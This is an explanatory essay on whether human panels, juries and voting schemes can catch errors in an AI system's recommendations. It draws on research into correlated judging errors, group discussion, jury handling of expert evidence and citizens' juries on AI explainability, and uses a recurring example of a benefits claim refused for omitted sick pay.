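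Effective votes don't directly give a panel's accuracy, so we use a model from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, where Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) predicted the accuracy of majority votes from individual accuracy and r. With r = 0.5, the model implies that our panel of seven would catch 61% of ordinary errors and 39% of persuasive ones by majority vote, almost the same as the 60% and 40% that a single reader catches. The one-objection rule would flag 70% of persuasive errors instead of 97%, and 42% of right outputs instead of 79%. Even the three-objection rule, which looked good earlier, would flag 47% of persuasive errors and 23% of right outputs, hardly better than one reader.

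The most detailed recent measurements of correlated errors come from panels of language models. They show how overlapping errors affect voting, but not how much human errors would overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. In the main test of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

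Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation and left them with the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes.

Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on similar items. This offers only limited encouragement for human panels, because the estimate came from labels drawn from a common pool, without tracking who gave each one. The annotators also hadn't read an AI's explanation, so the estimate leaves out the most important common cause here, which is that panel members all read the same explanation.

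Voting many times with one model is even less useful. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same model and found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 on one set of questions. For the smallest model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Their statistical model, which allows for correlation, typically missed the observed accuracy on these questions by 0.8 percentage points, while a prediction that assumed independence missed by 7.8 points.

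*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Voting works better when voters who are wrong choose different answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that this tends to happen when models' errors are less correlated, and that the right answer can then win with the most votes even without a majority. A panel that must accept or reject doesn't have this advantage, because everyone who is wrong casts the same vote. Members could instead write down their own count of insured weeks before they vote, ideally before they see the system's count of 24.

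For two checkers, the cost of overlap is easy to calculate. If they miss wrong outputs with probabilities m₁ and m₂, then both miss the same one with probability

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. If each person misses half of the wrong matches and their errors are independent, 25 in 100 wrong matches will get past both of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that number rises to 37 or 38.

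*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to test whether pairing language models from different families helps. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from each model's own error rate, which mixing families does not reduce. If the same is true of people, recruiting panel members from varied backgrounds will help less than making the omitted sick pay easier for each of them to find.

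Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give each model both a statement and its opposite, and any model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An authority could try this on a panel by showing it an explanation for refusing a claim and, on a different day, an explanation for granting the same claim. If most members accepted both, the authority would know that its explanations were too persuasive for the panel. The test would not detect members who consistently preferred the wrong explanation.

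### When groups amplify a bias

Overlapping errors are part of a wider question in psychology, whether groups are more or less biased than their members. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two directly, covering 15 kinds of bias. Groups were more biased in some, less biased in others and about the same in the rest. Greater bias in groups was the most common result, but not by enough to support a general rule.

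Kerr and colleagues argued that whether a group is more accurate than one person depends on how its members' opinions are initially distributed and how the group turns them into a decision. In their analysis, individual opinions determine how likely a group is to start with each possible split, such as five to two. A "social decision scheme" then gives the chance that a group with that split reaches each verdict. Under simple majority, a five-to-two group always reaches the verdict the five favour.

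Suppose a polished writing style makes each reader ten percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation. If the case is balanced, so that individual acceptance rises from 45% to 55%, the chance that a majority of seven accepts rises by 22 points, from 39% to 61%. If the recommendation is obviously weak and individual acceptance rises from 5% to 15%, the panel's acceptance rate rises by only about one point. The effect also shrinks when nearly everyone would accept anyway, but a panel in that position will accept the recommendation even if it is wrong, whatever the writing style.

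In a jury experiment that Kaplan and Miller published in 1978, mock jurors thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. After ten minutes of deliberation in juries of twelve, the difference was no longer significant. Kaplan and Miller argued that deliberation had turned the jurors' attention to the evidence. Kerr and colleagues pointed out that the evidence was either strong or weak, so most jurors already leaned one way, and majority rule alone would have produced the same pattern. A study that uses only cases with clearly strong or weak evidence could therefore make panels look resistant to persuasive explanations when they are not.

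Voting can't correct an omission either. A fact that doesn't change any member's vote can't change the panel's verdict, as long as the panel combines votes in the same way with or without that fact. If all seven members overlook the sick pay, the panel will refuse the claim, just as one person who overlooked it would.

The best case for a panel is a decision scheme called "truth wins", where one member with the right answer is enough to persuade the whole group. If seven members each had a 40% chance of catching a persuasive error, the panel would catch 97% of such errors. The one-objection rule gives the same figure but produces many more false alarms, because under "truth wins" a member with a mistaken objection would fail to convince the others. Kerr and colleagues take the conditions for this scheme from earlier work by Laughlin and Ellis. Members need a shared idea of what counts as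 correct, enough information to find the answer, and the ability to recognise it when they hear it. A member who finds the answer also needs the skill, time and motivation to explain it. Together these conditions make up *demonstrability*, or how easily someone with the right answer can show others that it is right.

A group can choose a wrong answer because its members find it more convincing than the right one. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of four worked on problems that tempt people to judge two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone, which can never be true. When three members had started with the right answer and one with the wrong one, the group still chose the wrong answer 58% of the time.

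To show the rest of the benefits panel that sick pay counts, the woman who remembers it would need a copy of the rule.

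## Does discussion make a group more accurate?

Discussion helps most when a member who has the right answer can prove it to the others. Patrick Laughlin, an American psychologist who studied how groups solve problems, placed tasks on a scale from *intellective* to *judgmental*. Intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, have answers that people can show to be correct by rules they all accept, so one member with the right answer can often persuade the whole group. In judgmental tasks, such as choosing the better of two paintings, nobody can prove an answer correct, so the majority usually wins.

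A task's place on the scale depends partly on who is doing it. An algebra problem has no demonstrable answer for people who never learned algebra. The benefit claim is close to the intellective end if the seven people have the sick pay rules in front of them, and much further from it if they don't.

### A puzzle with four cards

The best-known example is a puzzle by the British psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule?

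The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Most people turn the A but miss the 7, and many turn the 4, which can't break the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students Wason tested were right, while 46% chose A and 4.

Groups do far better on the puzzle than individuals. When Moshman and Geil gave it to American students in 1998, about 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 70% of groups of five or six who discussed it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024) lists two other comparisons of individuals with groups, 9% against 50% and 20% against 63%, and notes that such studies have mostly used Western participants.

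Voting could not have produced this. If each person has a 9% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right less than 1% of the time. Even under "truth wins", a group of five would succeed only when at least one member had solved the puzzle alone:

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%

The chance that a group of six includes at least one member who starts with the right answer is 43%. In Moshman and Geil's study, 70% of groups reached the right answer, which suggests that some groups worked it out even though no member had it at the start.

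### Arguments and confidence

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used another puzzle to test whether people with the right answer win others over simply by sounding more confident. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her.

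The researchers gave 215 people the puzzle online and then showed each of them another participant's written argument against their answer. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle changed their answer. People who had been very confident in their wrong answer switched about as often as those who had been less confident. In a control version, the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people with the right answer. This means readers were responding to the logic and not just to a convincing tone.

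The same thing happened face to face. Swiss students first solved the puzzle alone, and 22% got it right. After they talked in groups of three to five, 63% had the right answer. Eleven groups started with at least one correct member, and all eleven reached the right answer, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. Three more groups solved the puzzle although none of their members had solved it alone.

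That perfect record leaves out one group that had a correct member but still gave the wrong answer. The group erred because its members argued that a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues found this defensible and excluded the group from the analysis. A benefits panel could easily have the same kind of argument about what "insured work" means.

Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles on which arguments should matter most, and they describe earlier studies in which confidence mattered more. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs of people easy maths problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that people who alone had the right answer tended not to speak up if they weren't sure of it. If the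 woman who remembers the sick-pay rule thinks it may have changed since her own claim, she may never mention it to the other six.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017), the surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it. It spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

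### Spotting lies

A panel checking an AI explanation often has to decide whether to believe what it has been told, which is less clear-cut than solving a logic puzzle. The closest older experiments are by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago, who tested in 2015 whether groups are better than individuals at detecting lies. Most people are bad at this. In a large 2006 review, Bond and DePaulo put average accuracy at 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

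Klein and Epley ran four experiments on lie detection. Scientific American reports that groups were up to 8.5% more accurate than individuals at exposing lies, but no better at recognising truths. Groups of three and six did equally well. In the first two experiments, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*, participants watched ten videos of people making statements, and either one person or a group of three decided whether each statement was true. The third used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose contestants lie to each other for prizes of up to £100,000.

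In AI oversight terms, the groups rejected more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, whereas greater suspicion alone would have increased both kinds of rejection.

The fourth experiment compared discussion with voting. Some groups discussed the statements before anyone judged them, while in others the members first made separate judgements. Klein and Epley concluded that the advantage came from the discussion itself, because pooling the members' separate judgements did not produce it. Voting could add little accuracy, because if each of three people is right 54% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 56% of the time. Klein's explanation is that people who talk hear about things they had missed.

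This is encouraging for panels. Nobody in those groups could prove that a speaker was lying, so discussion can evidently help a little even when demonstrability is low. But the speakers were on video, so viewers could compare their hesitations and expressions. A written AI explanation has none of these cues, and a system that overlooks sick pay isn't lying.

Voting can work as well as discussion for judging written claims. When students judged whether social media posts were true, groups of three who discussed each post caught more false ones than students working alone, but only about as many as a majority vote of three separate students would have. Students working alone were already right about four times in five on the false posts, so a majority vote was likely to be right too.

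Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, compared discussion with having more time to think. They asked 111 students to rate two real and two fake news stories, then reconsider each one, either in a six-minute conversation among three people or by writing down their reasoning alone. On a six-point scale, accuracy on fake stories rose by 0.51 after discussion and by 0.20 after writing, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Accuracy on real stories did not improve, and if anything fell slightly. The study is weak evidence that discussion helps more than reflecting alone, because it used only two fake stories and the difference between the methods only just reached significance (p = .047).

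### When the majority starts out wrong

*Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) reports the most useful experiment for a panel that must accept or reject. Small groups decided by majority vote whether statements were true or false. Half the statements concerned politics or general knowledge, and half were claims by real politicians. Only some groups could chat freely before voting.

Chatting made groups more accurate on hard statements, which individuals tended to get wrong, and less accurate on easy ones, which individuals tended to get right. Majority voting has nearly the opposite effect.

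Burdea and Woon considered two ways discussion might work. If members reason together, each becomes more likely to be right before voting. If they only exchange information that already points the same way, their opinions converge and their initial beliefs get stronger. If each of the seven benefits panel members has a 40% chance of catching a persuasive error and they vote independently, the majority catches it 29% of the time. If discussion raised each member's chance to 60% and they still voted independently, that figure would rise to 71%. If discussion only brought their opinions into line, the panel would do about as badly as before, but its members would feel surer of the result.

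In the transcripts, participants announced how they meant to vote, but they also shared related facts, raised doubts and reasoned together, especially on the hard statements. The loss on easy statements matters because an AI system good enough to be in use will mostly produce correct recommendations, and a panel that discusses all of them may end up rejecting some. Panels could limit this loss by discussing only the cases on which members' separate votes differ, although they would then miss any error that no member had noticed.

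### Two people, or many small groups

Whether discussion helps also depends on how similar the members' abilities are. In a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people viewed a pair of very brief images and each said which one contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer. Pairs with similar ability at the task did better than their better member alone, even when they weren't told whether their answers were right, but pairs with very different abilities did worse.

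The researchers explained both results with a model in which partners tell each other how sure they are and follow whoever is surer. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each partner is to the difference between the images, then

pair's sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two partners with a sensitivity of 1 each would together reach 1.41. If one has 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, less than the better partner alone. The pair gains only if the weaker partner has at least 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity. This is because the pair gives both partners' confidence equal weight, even though a person who sees poorly can feel just as sure as one who sees well.

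On questions like these, a group may be able to get most of the benefit of discussion without talking. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Koriat (2012) in which *confidence-weighted voting* reproduced the outcome of group discussion on perceptual and general-knowledge questions. Each person's judgement counts in proportion to the confidence they report. This will work badly on the benefits panel if members have taken their confidence from the system's 95%, because the weights then won't show who has noticed a mistake.

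There is quite strong evidence that discussion makes numerical estimates more accurate. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people estimated quantities such as the number of deaths from heart disease, and some of them interacted online before estimating again. The second estimates were more accurate, even though people in groups tend to conform to the majority.

Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of more than 5,000 people questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, 2017; final version 2018). People answered alone, then had a minute in groups of five to agree on a number. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers.

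This design combines the advantages of discussion and voting. Members of a small group can correct each other, and because the groups never meet, one group's mistake does not spread to the others. An authority could do something similar by having several panels consider the same file separately, but the gain would probably be smaller. Estimates that are too high and too low cancel out when averaged, but accept-or-reject verdicts don't, and all the panels would have read the same misleading explanation.

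### What groups leave unsaid

The most serious weakness of discussion for the benefits panel is that people talk about what they all already know. Stasser and Titus demonstrated this in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. Suppose candidate A has eight good points and candidate B has four. Each of the group's four members knows all of B's good points but only two of A's, and each knows a different two. Everyone arrives preferring B, although together they know enough to see that A is better. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The groups in the experiment could have pooled what they knew, but they usually chose the candidate who had been most popular before the discussion.

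In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, and found that groups mentioned far more of the information that all members shared than of the information only one had. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Hastie, Burrows and Xia (2016) report in *Information-Pooling in Wisdom of Crowds Judgments* that most tests have found no dramatic advantage for groups that share information before judging, but they argue that sharing does help with certain kinds of problem.

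An AI explanation can accidentally create a hidden profile, because all seven members have read it and will mostly discuss what it contains. If the system left something out, at most one member will happen to remember it.

Some remedies have worked in experiments. In 1992 Stasser and Stewart gave groups a murder mystery and told some groups that the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit. Those groups discussed more of the critical clues and solved the case more often than groups that thought they were only judging which suspect was most likely. Other studies found that groups bring up more unshared information when members know who is an expert on what. The chair of the benefits panel could say that the file has a right answer and, before anyone gives a verdict, ask each member what they know about the subject beyond the explanation. But asking works only if members realise that what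 they know is relevant.

### Early majorities and extreme views

A member who speaks up may still give way to the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, actors posing as participants all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participants went along with them about a third of the time. Panel members may well do the same over a rule they half remember, since it is harder to be sure of than a line they can see. Asch also found that participants went along with the wrong answer only about a quarter as often when one of the actors gave the right one.

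As a simple precaution, members can write down their verdicts and reasons before anyone speaks. This preserves any objections even if members later change their minds, and a dissenter may find out that she has an ally. Carbone and colleagues had every member present an argument in turn before the open discussion, so that nobody could dominate from the start. They did not test how much this contributed.

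Groups can also move to extremes. In 2005 Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberal groups were more liberal, the conservative groups were more conservative, and members of each group agreed with each other more than before. A benefits panel whose members all start suspicious of claimants could end up more willing to accept a refusal than any of them would have been alone.

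These groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people, and their questions had no right answer against which they could correct their views. Results are better on factual questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made crowds more accurate and less polarised despite their political biases.

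The form in which people share their judgements also affects accuracy. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* (Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker, 2021), members of online networks judged news stories together. Sharing estimates of how likely a story was to be true improved both individual and group judgements and eliminated polarisation, while sharing verdicts of true or false reduced how much people learned from each other. A member who says "about 60% likely to be right" lets the others know that she has doubts, so they can ask about them, whereas just saying "accept" would hide those doubts.

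### Can a panel member prove the AI wrong?

None of these experiments asked a group to assess an AI's explanation, so applying their results to panels that do is an inference. Discussion should help most when a member who spots a flaw can easily show it to the others, and much less when the panel has to take the AI's claim on trust.

Whether the group can settle the question of the missing sick pay by demonstration depends on the documents it has. If it has the payroll record and the rule, the woman who remembers the sick pay can point to the three weeks and the clause that counts them, then add three to 24. The other six can follow each step, as they could with the argument about the card with the 7. Without those documents, she has only her memory, while the system has cited a rule, so its mistaken answer appears better supported than her correct one.

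A group that reasons well enough will solve Wason's puzzle, because everything it needs is printed on the cards and in the rule. But if an AI explanation omits a fact that nobody in the room knows, the group cannot recover that fact by reasoning about the explanation.

Some AI claims would be hard to refute even with all the documents. Suppose the system had refused the benefit because it rated the employer's letter as probably forged, based on patterns in thousands of earlier letters. A member who thought the letter looked genuine might be right, but she could not show the others that the system had misread the pattern. Their decision would probably depend on how many agreed with her and how confident she sounded. Klein and Epley's results suggest that talking might still help a little if members had noticed different odd details in the letter, but the authority would do better to phone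 the employer.

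## How do trial juries and citizens' juries handle expert evidence?

Trial juries are the longest-running example of lay people judging experts they cannot check. In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand pointed out that courts call experts because jurors lack their knowledge, which leaves jurors poorly equipped to choose between two experts who disagree. The benefits panel has a similar problem with the system's explanation, but a jury usually also hears from the other side.

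Researchers can seldom judge whether real verdicts are correct, because many cases have no single correct verdict. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews several ways around this. One is to ask the judge in a jury trial what verdict they would have given. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of trials, both criminal and civil. They agreed about as often in difficult cases as in easy ones, so juries' failure to follow the evidence probably wasn't the main reason for the disagreements. But judges can be wrong too. Only about 7% of US federal judges majored in science or technology at college, and an expert who misleads a jury may also mislead the judge.

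The legal scholar Richard Lempert instead examined thirteen long or technical trials one by one, and rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. One of the trials that went less well concerned asbestosis, a lung disease. The plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury therefore awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as severely ill as the lead plaintiff. The jurors reasoned sensibly from what they had heard, as the benefits panel would if it refused a claim with 24 weeks on record.

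### Errors of fact and errors of law

Verdicts reveal little about how juries deliberate. For *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, Ellsworth (1989) recorded 18 twelve-person mock juries as they discussed a murder case for an hour. The jurors, 216 adults in California, had watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of a real trial. Nobody disputed that the defendant had killed the victim with a knife. The jurors had to decide whether the killing was first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter or no crime.

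Jurors corrected each other's factual mistakes through discussion. The defendant said the victim had attacked him with a razor, but the coroner had found the razor folded in the victim's back pocket. Most juries raised this early, dropped it and came back to it later. Some jurors suggested that the victim had put the razor away by reflex after being stabbed, or that a passer-by had put it in his pocket, and the others eventually talked them out of these ideas. By the end of the hour, no jury still had an important fact wrong.

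The juries did much worse on the law. Even with generous marking, only 51% of their statements about it were correct, and 21% were clearly wrong. When a jury changed its position on a legal point, it was almost as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one (48%) as the reverse (52%). The most forceful speaker usually prevailed. On two juries, members who had wanted to acquit switched to manslaughter because others persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter, a category the judge had told them did not apply.

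Ellsworth also tested the jurors afterwards, along with 72 people who had watched the trial but not discussed it. The jurors, who had deliberated for an hour, knew the facts better than the others but understood the law no better. They averaged 11.7 out of 18 on true-or-false questions about the law, where guessing would score 9. Ellsworth calls this no different from guessing, but an average that far above 9 across some 200 people seems unlikely to be chance.

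On the benefits panel, the three weeks of sick pay are a matter of fact, but whether they count as insured work is a matter of law. If the panel behaved like these juries, it would probably get the payroll record right and then follow whoever sounded most certain about the rule. Discussion works best when members recognise a right answer when they hear it, and Ellsworth's jurors often failed to recognise right answers on points of law.

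The jurors' task was hard, though, because they heard half an hour of legal instructions at the end of the video, and the experimenters refused to help two juries that asked about them. Ellsworth blames the courts more than the jurors, since real juries also tended to hear the law in convoluted language, after the evidence, and without a copy to take with them. A panel given a plainly written copy of the rule might do considerably better.

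The jurors also gave authority to people who claimed it. In ten of the 18 juries, the foreman was a man who said he had experience. Sixteen of the foremen were men, although 65% of the jurors were women. The foremen were only slightly more likely than the other jurors to have served on a real jury (39% compared with 36%).

Nine juries began with a vote and nine with discussion. Those that began with discussion talked more about the important issues and brought out more facts, perhaps because their members had no announced position to defend. With so few juries, this is only suggestive. It also does not rule out having members write down a private verdict first, which commits them less than a show of hands.

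### Two hairs in a sweatshirt

Ellsworth's case was a simple stabbing with little scientific evidence. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, tested jurors on technical evidence. They recruited 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty, formed them into 60 juries of eight, and showed them a video of a bank robbery trial. Police had found two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt near the bank, and the hairs' mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this kind of DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it.

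The prosecution's expert said the match excluded 99.98% of white men, which left six in the local population who could have been the source. The defence's expert accepted the match but put the figure at 99.80%, which left 57. The defence also pointed out that the defendant had a wayward half-brother in town, but they shared only a father, so the half-brother would not have shared the defendant's mitochondrial DNA.

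The jurors understood the biology fairly well. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (National Institute of Justice, 2005) reports that 90% knew that mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother, and that the jurors rejected the story about the half-brother.

Jurors had more trouble with the statistics. Some accepted the prosecutor's argument that there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. But if he was one of six local men who could have left the hairs, and the hairs were the only evidence, the chance that they were his would be about 17%. Using the defence's estimate of how many men could have left them, it would be about 2%. The rest of the case against him had to come from other evidence, such as a scar on his cheek. Other jurors made the opposite mistake and agreed with the defence that the hairs were worthless because they could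 have come from someone else, although the match had narrowed thousands of men down to a handful.

The system's 95% figure could mislead the benefits panel in a similar way. If it means that 95% of all the system's recommendations are right, the system could still be wrong on every claim that involves sick pay.

The study also tested four aids. Ten juries had none, and the other fifty could take notes. Of these, some could also put questions to an expert through the judge, some had a checklist, some had a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, and some had all four aids. The checklist asked, step by step, whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's, whether the laboratory had read the DNA correctly, whether the samples matched, how common the profile was, and how many local men could have left the hairs. Jurors who answered no to any of the first three questions were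 told that the DNA would not help to identify the robber.

None of the groups with aids understood the evidence significantly better after deliberation than the juries with no aids. But jurors who had a notebook as well as their notes did better than those who could only take notes, and so did jurors who had all four aids. When the researchers compared everyone who had a particular aid with everyone who didn't, across all the groups, jurors with notebooks and jurors with checklists did better on some of the tests. The notebook included the checklist, so it is hard to tell how much its slides and glossary added. Jurors who used their notebook or checklist also outscored those who had one but didn't use it, though this may be because they were more conscientious.

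Note-taking and questions made no measurable difference. Only 22% of the jurors who could ask questions did so. Hans points out that both often help in other studies, and that jurors need notes less when a trial lasts only an hour.

Deliberation seemed to help more than any aid. Jurors understood the DNA evidence better after deliberating, and those with less formal education gained the most. But every jury deliberated, so part of the gain could have come from answering similar questions a second time.

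### Opposing experts and cross-examination

Courts rely on opposing lawyers to expose weak science. Hans describes a mock-jury experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) in which community members read a case summary with testimony from a defence expert. The research behind the testimony was either good or poor, and some participants also heard an opposing expert.

The jurors recognised that the good research was better than the poor research, but the opposing expert made them more sceptical of both. In the terms used earlier for the stricter benefits panel, this changed the jurors' threshold without improving their sensitivity. In an earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues (1999), cross-examination did not make students better at noticing flaws in an expert's research either.

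Opposing experts have had more effect when they criticised the particular piece of evidence. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) tested rebuttals to a prosecution fingerprint match. A defence expert could neutralise the match by saying either that the crime-scene print was too poor for a definite judgement or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about how examiners work and how often they make mistakes was less effective. But in a 2024 experiment by Garrett and others, general testimony about research on the limits of firearms examination did reduce the impact of a prosecution expert.

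Either way, a rebuttal that makes jurors discount a match helps only if the match is unreliable. On the benefits panel, a critic who said that such systems often make mistakes would give the seven members a reason to doubt every recommendation. They could check a more specific criticism, such as that this system had left out three weeks of sick pay.

Jurors do seem willing to examine the substance of expert evidence. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues had rare access to 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only about 6% concerned the expert's credentials or experience, while a third concerned causation. In the recorded deliberations, the jurors who best understood the evidence helped the others and tended to have the most influence. These findings are much more encouraging than Ellsworth's, possibly because the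 jurors were arguing about evidence they had been able to question rather than legal definitions a judge had read to them.

### Proposed Rule 707

Courts also try to keep unreliable science from reaching jurors. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge checks whether an expert's methods are reliable before the jury hears the testimony. A party might avoid that check by presenting a machine's output without an expert, such as an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice trial that concludes the doctor missed a diagnosis. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) explains that a proposed Rule 707 would close this loophole by requiring the output to be the product of reliable principles and methods, applied to the facts of the case.

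The rule is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to the LexBlog article by the law firm Proskauer. The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that it then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis.

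In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), dated 17 May, the advisory committee recommended no action on proposed FRE 707 for now. It revised the text, planned further study, and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary and how to word it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI evidence.

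Even if courts adopt Rule 707, it will only filter what jurors hear. A usually reliable system could pass the judge's check and still be wrong in the case at hand, leaving the jury to catch the mistake.

### Two British juries on accuracy and explanation

A trial jury decides what happened in one case. A *citizens' jury* is a small, roughly representative group of the public that hears witnesses on a policy question, discusses it and makes recommendations. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation, developed the method in the 1970s.

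In February 2019, two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The UK's data protection regulator and a patient safety research centre commissioned the juries, which each had 18 members and lasted five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

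A social enterprise, Citizens' Juries CIC, ran the project. It recruited jurors through advertisements, mostly on a job website. It chose 36 of 451 applicants to match the population of England by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and a national survey on attitudes to automation. It excluded people with specialist knowledge and paid each juror £500. It wrote the brief for the expert witnesses and used it to select them. Two facilitators from the Jefferson Center led both juries, and three independent reviewers checked the scenarios, witness briefs and presentations for bias towards either side.

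According to the Jefferson Center, the jurors spent the first two days learning about AI and data protection law, then heard one expert argue for performance and another for explainability. On the third and fourth days they considered four scenarios. For each, they watched a video of someone from the field, questioned a computer scientist about how AI would work there, and discussed the options in small groups. They then voted anonymously and gave as many as three reasons. They spent the last day drawing general conclusions.

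In every scenario, the jurors chose between three systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Scenario | A: full explanation, least accurate | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation, most accurate |
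|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Charging or rehabilitating minor offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health scenarios, jurors wanted accuracy because it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They noted that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared getting a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came out in.

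For job applications, jurors doubted that there was always one best candidate, so they saw less benefit in accuracy. They wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time. In the criminal justice scenario, they wanted the offender to understand the decision and have a chance to change, and people to be able to challenge biased data. Some jurors disagreed and thought an AI could correct the biases of individual police officers.

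Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a blanket right to an explanation may not match what the public wants, and that policy should vary by field. Going by the jurors' votes, a benefit claim would probably be closer to the job application case than to the kidney transplant case, because a refused claimant who knows the reason can correct her record or appeal.

The contrast in the table between health and other fields is less secure than it looks, because the votes may partly reflect which witnesses the jurors heard. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from rejected applicants or offenders.

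One jury of 18 is also a small sample. The two juries heard the same presentations and had the same facilitators, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. If the regulator had commissioned only one jury, the finding on recruitment would have depended on which city it picked.

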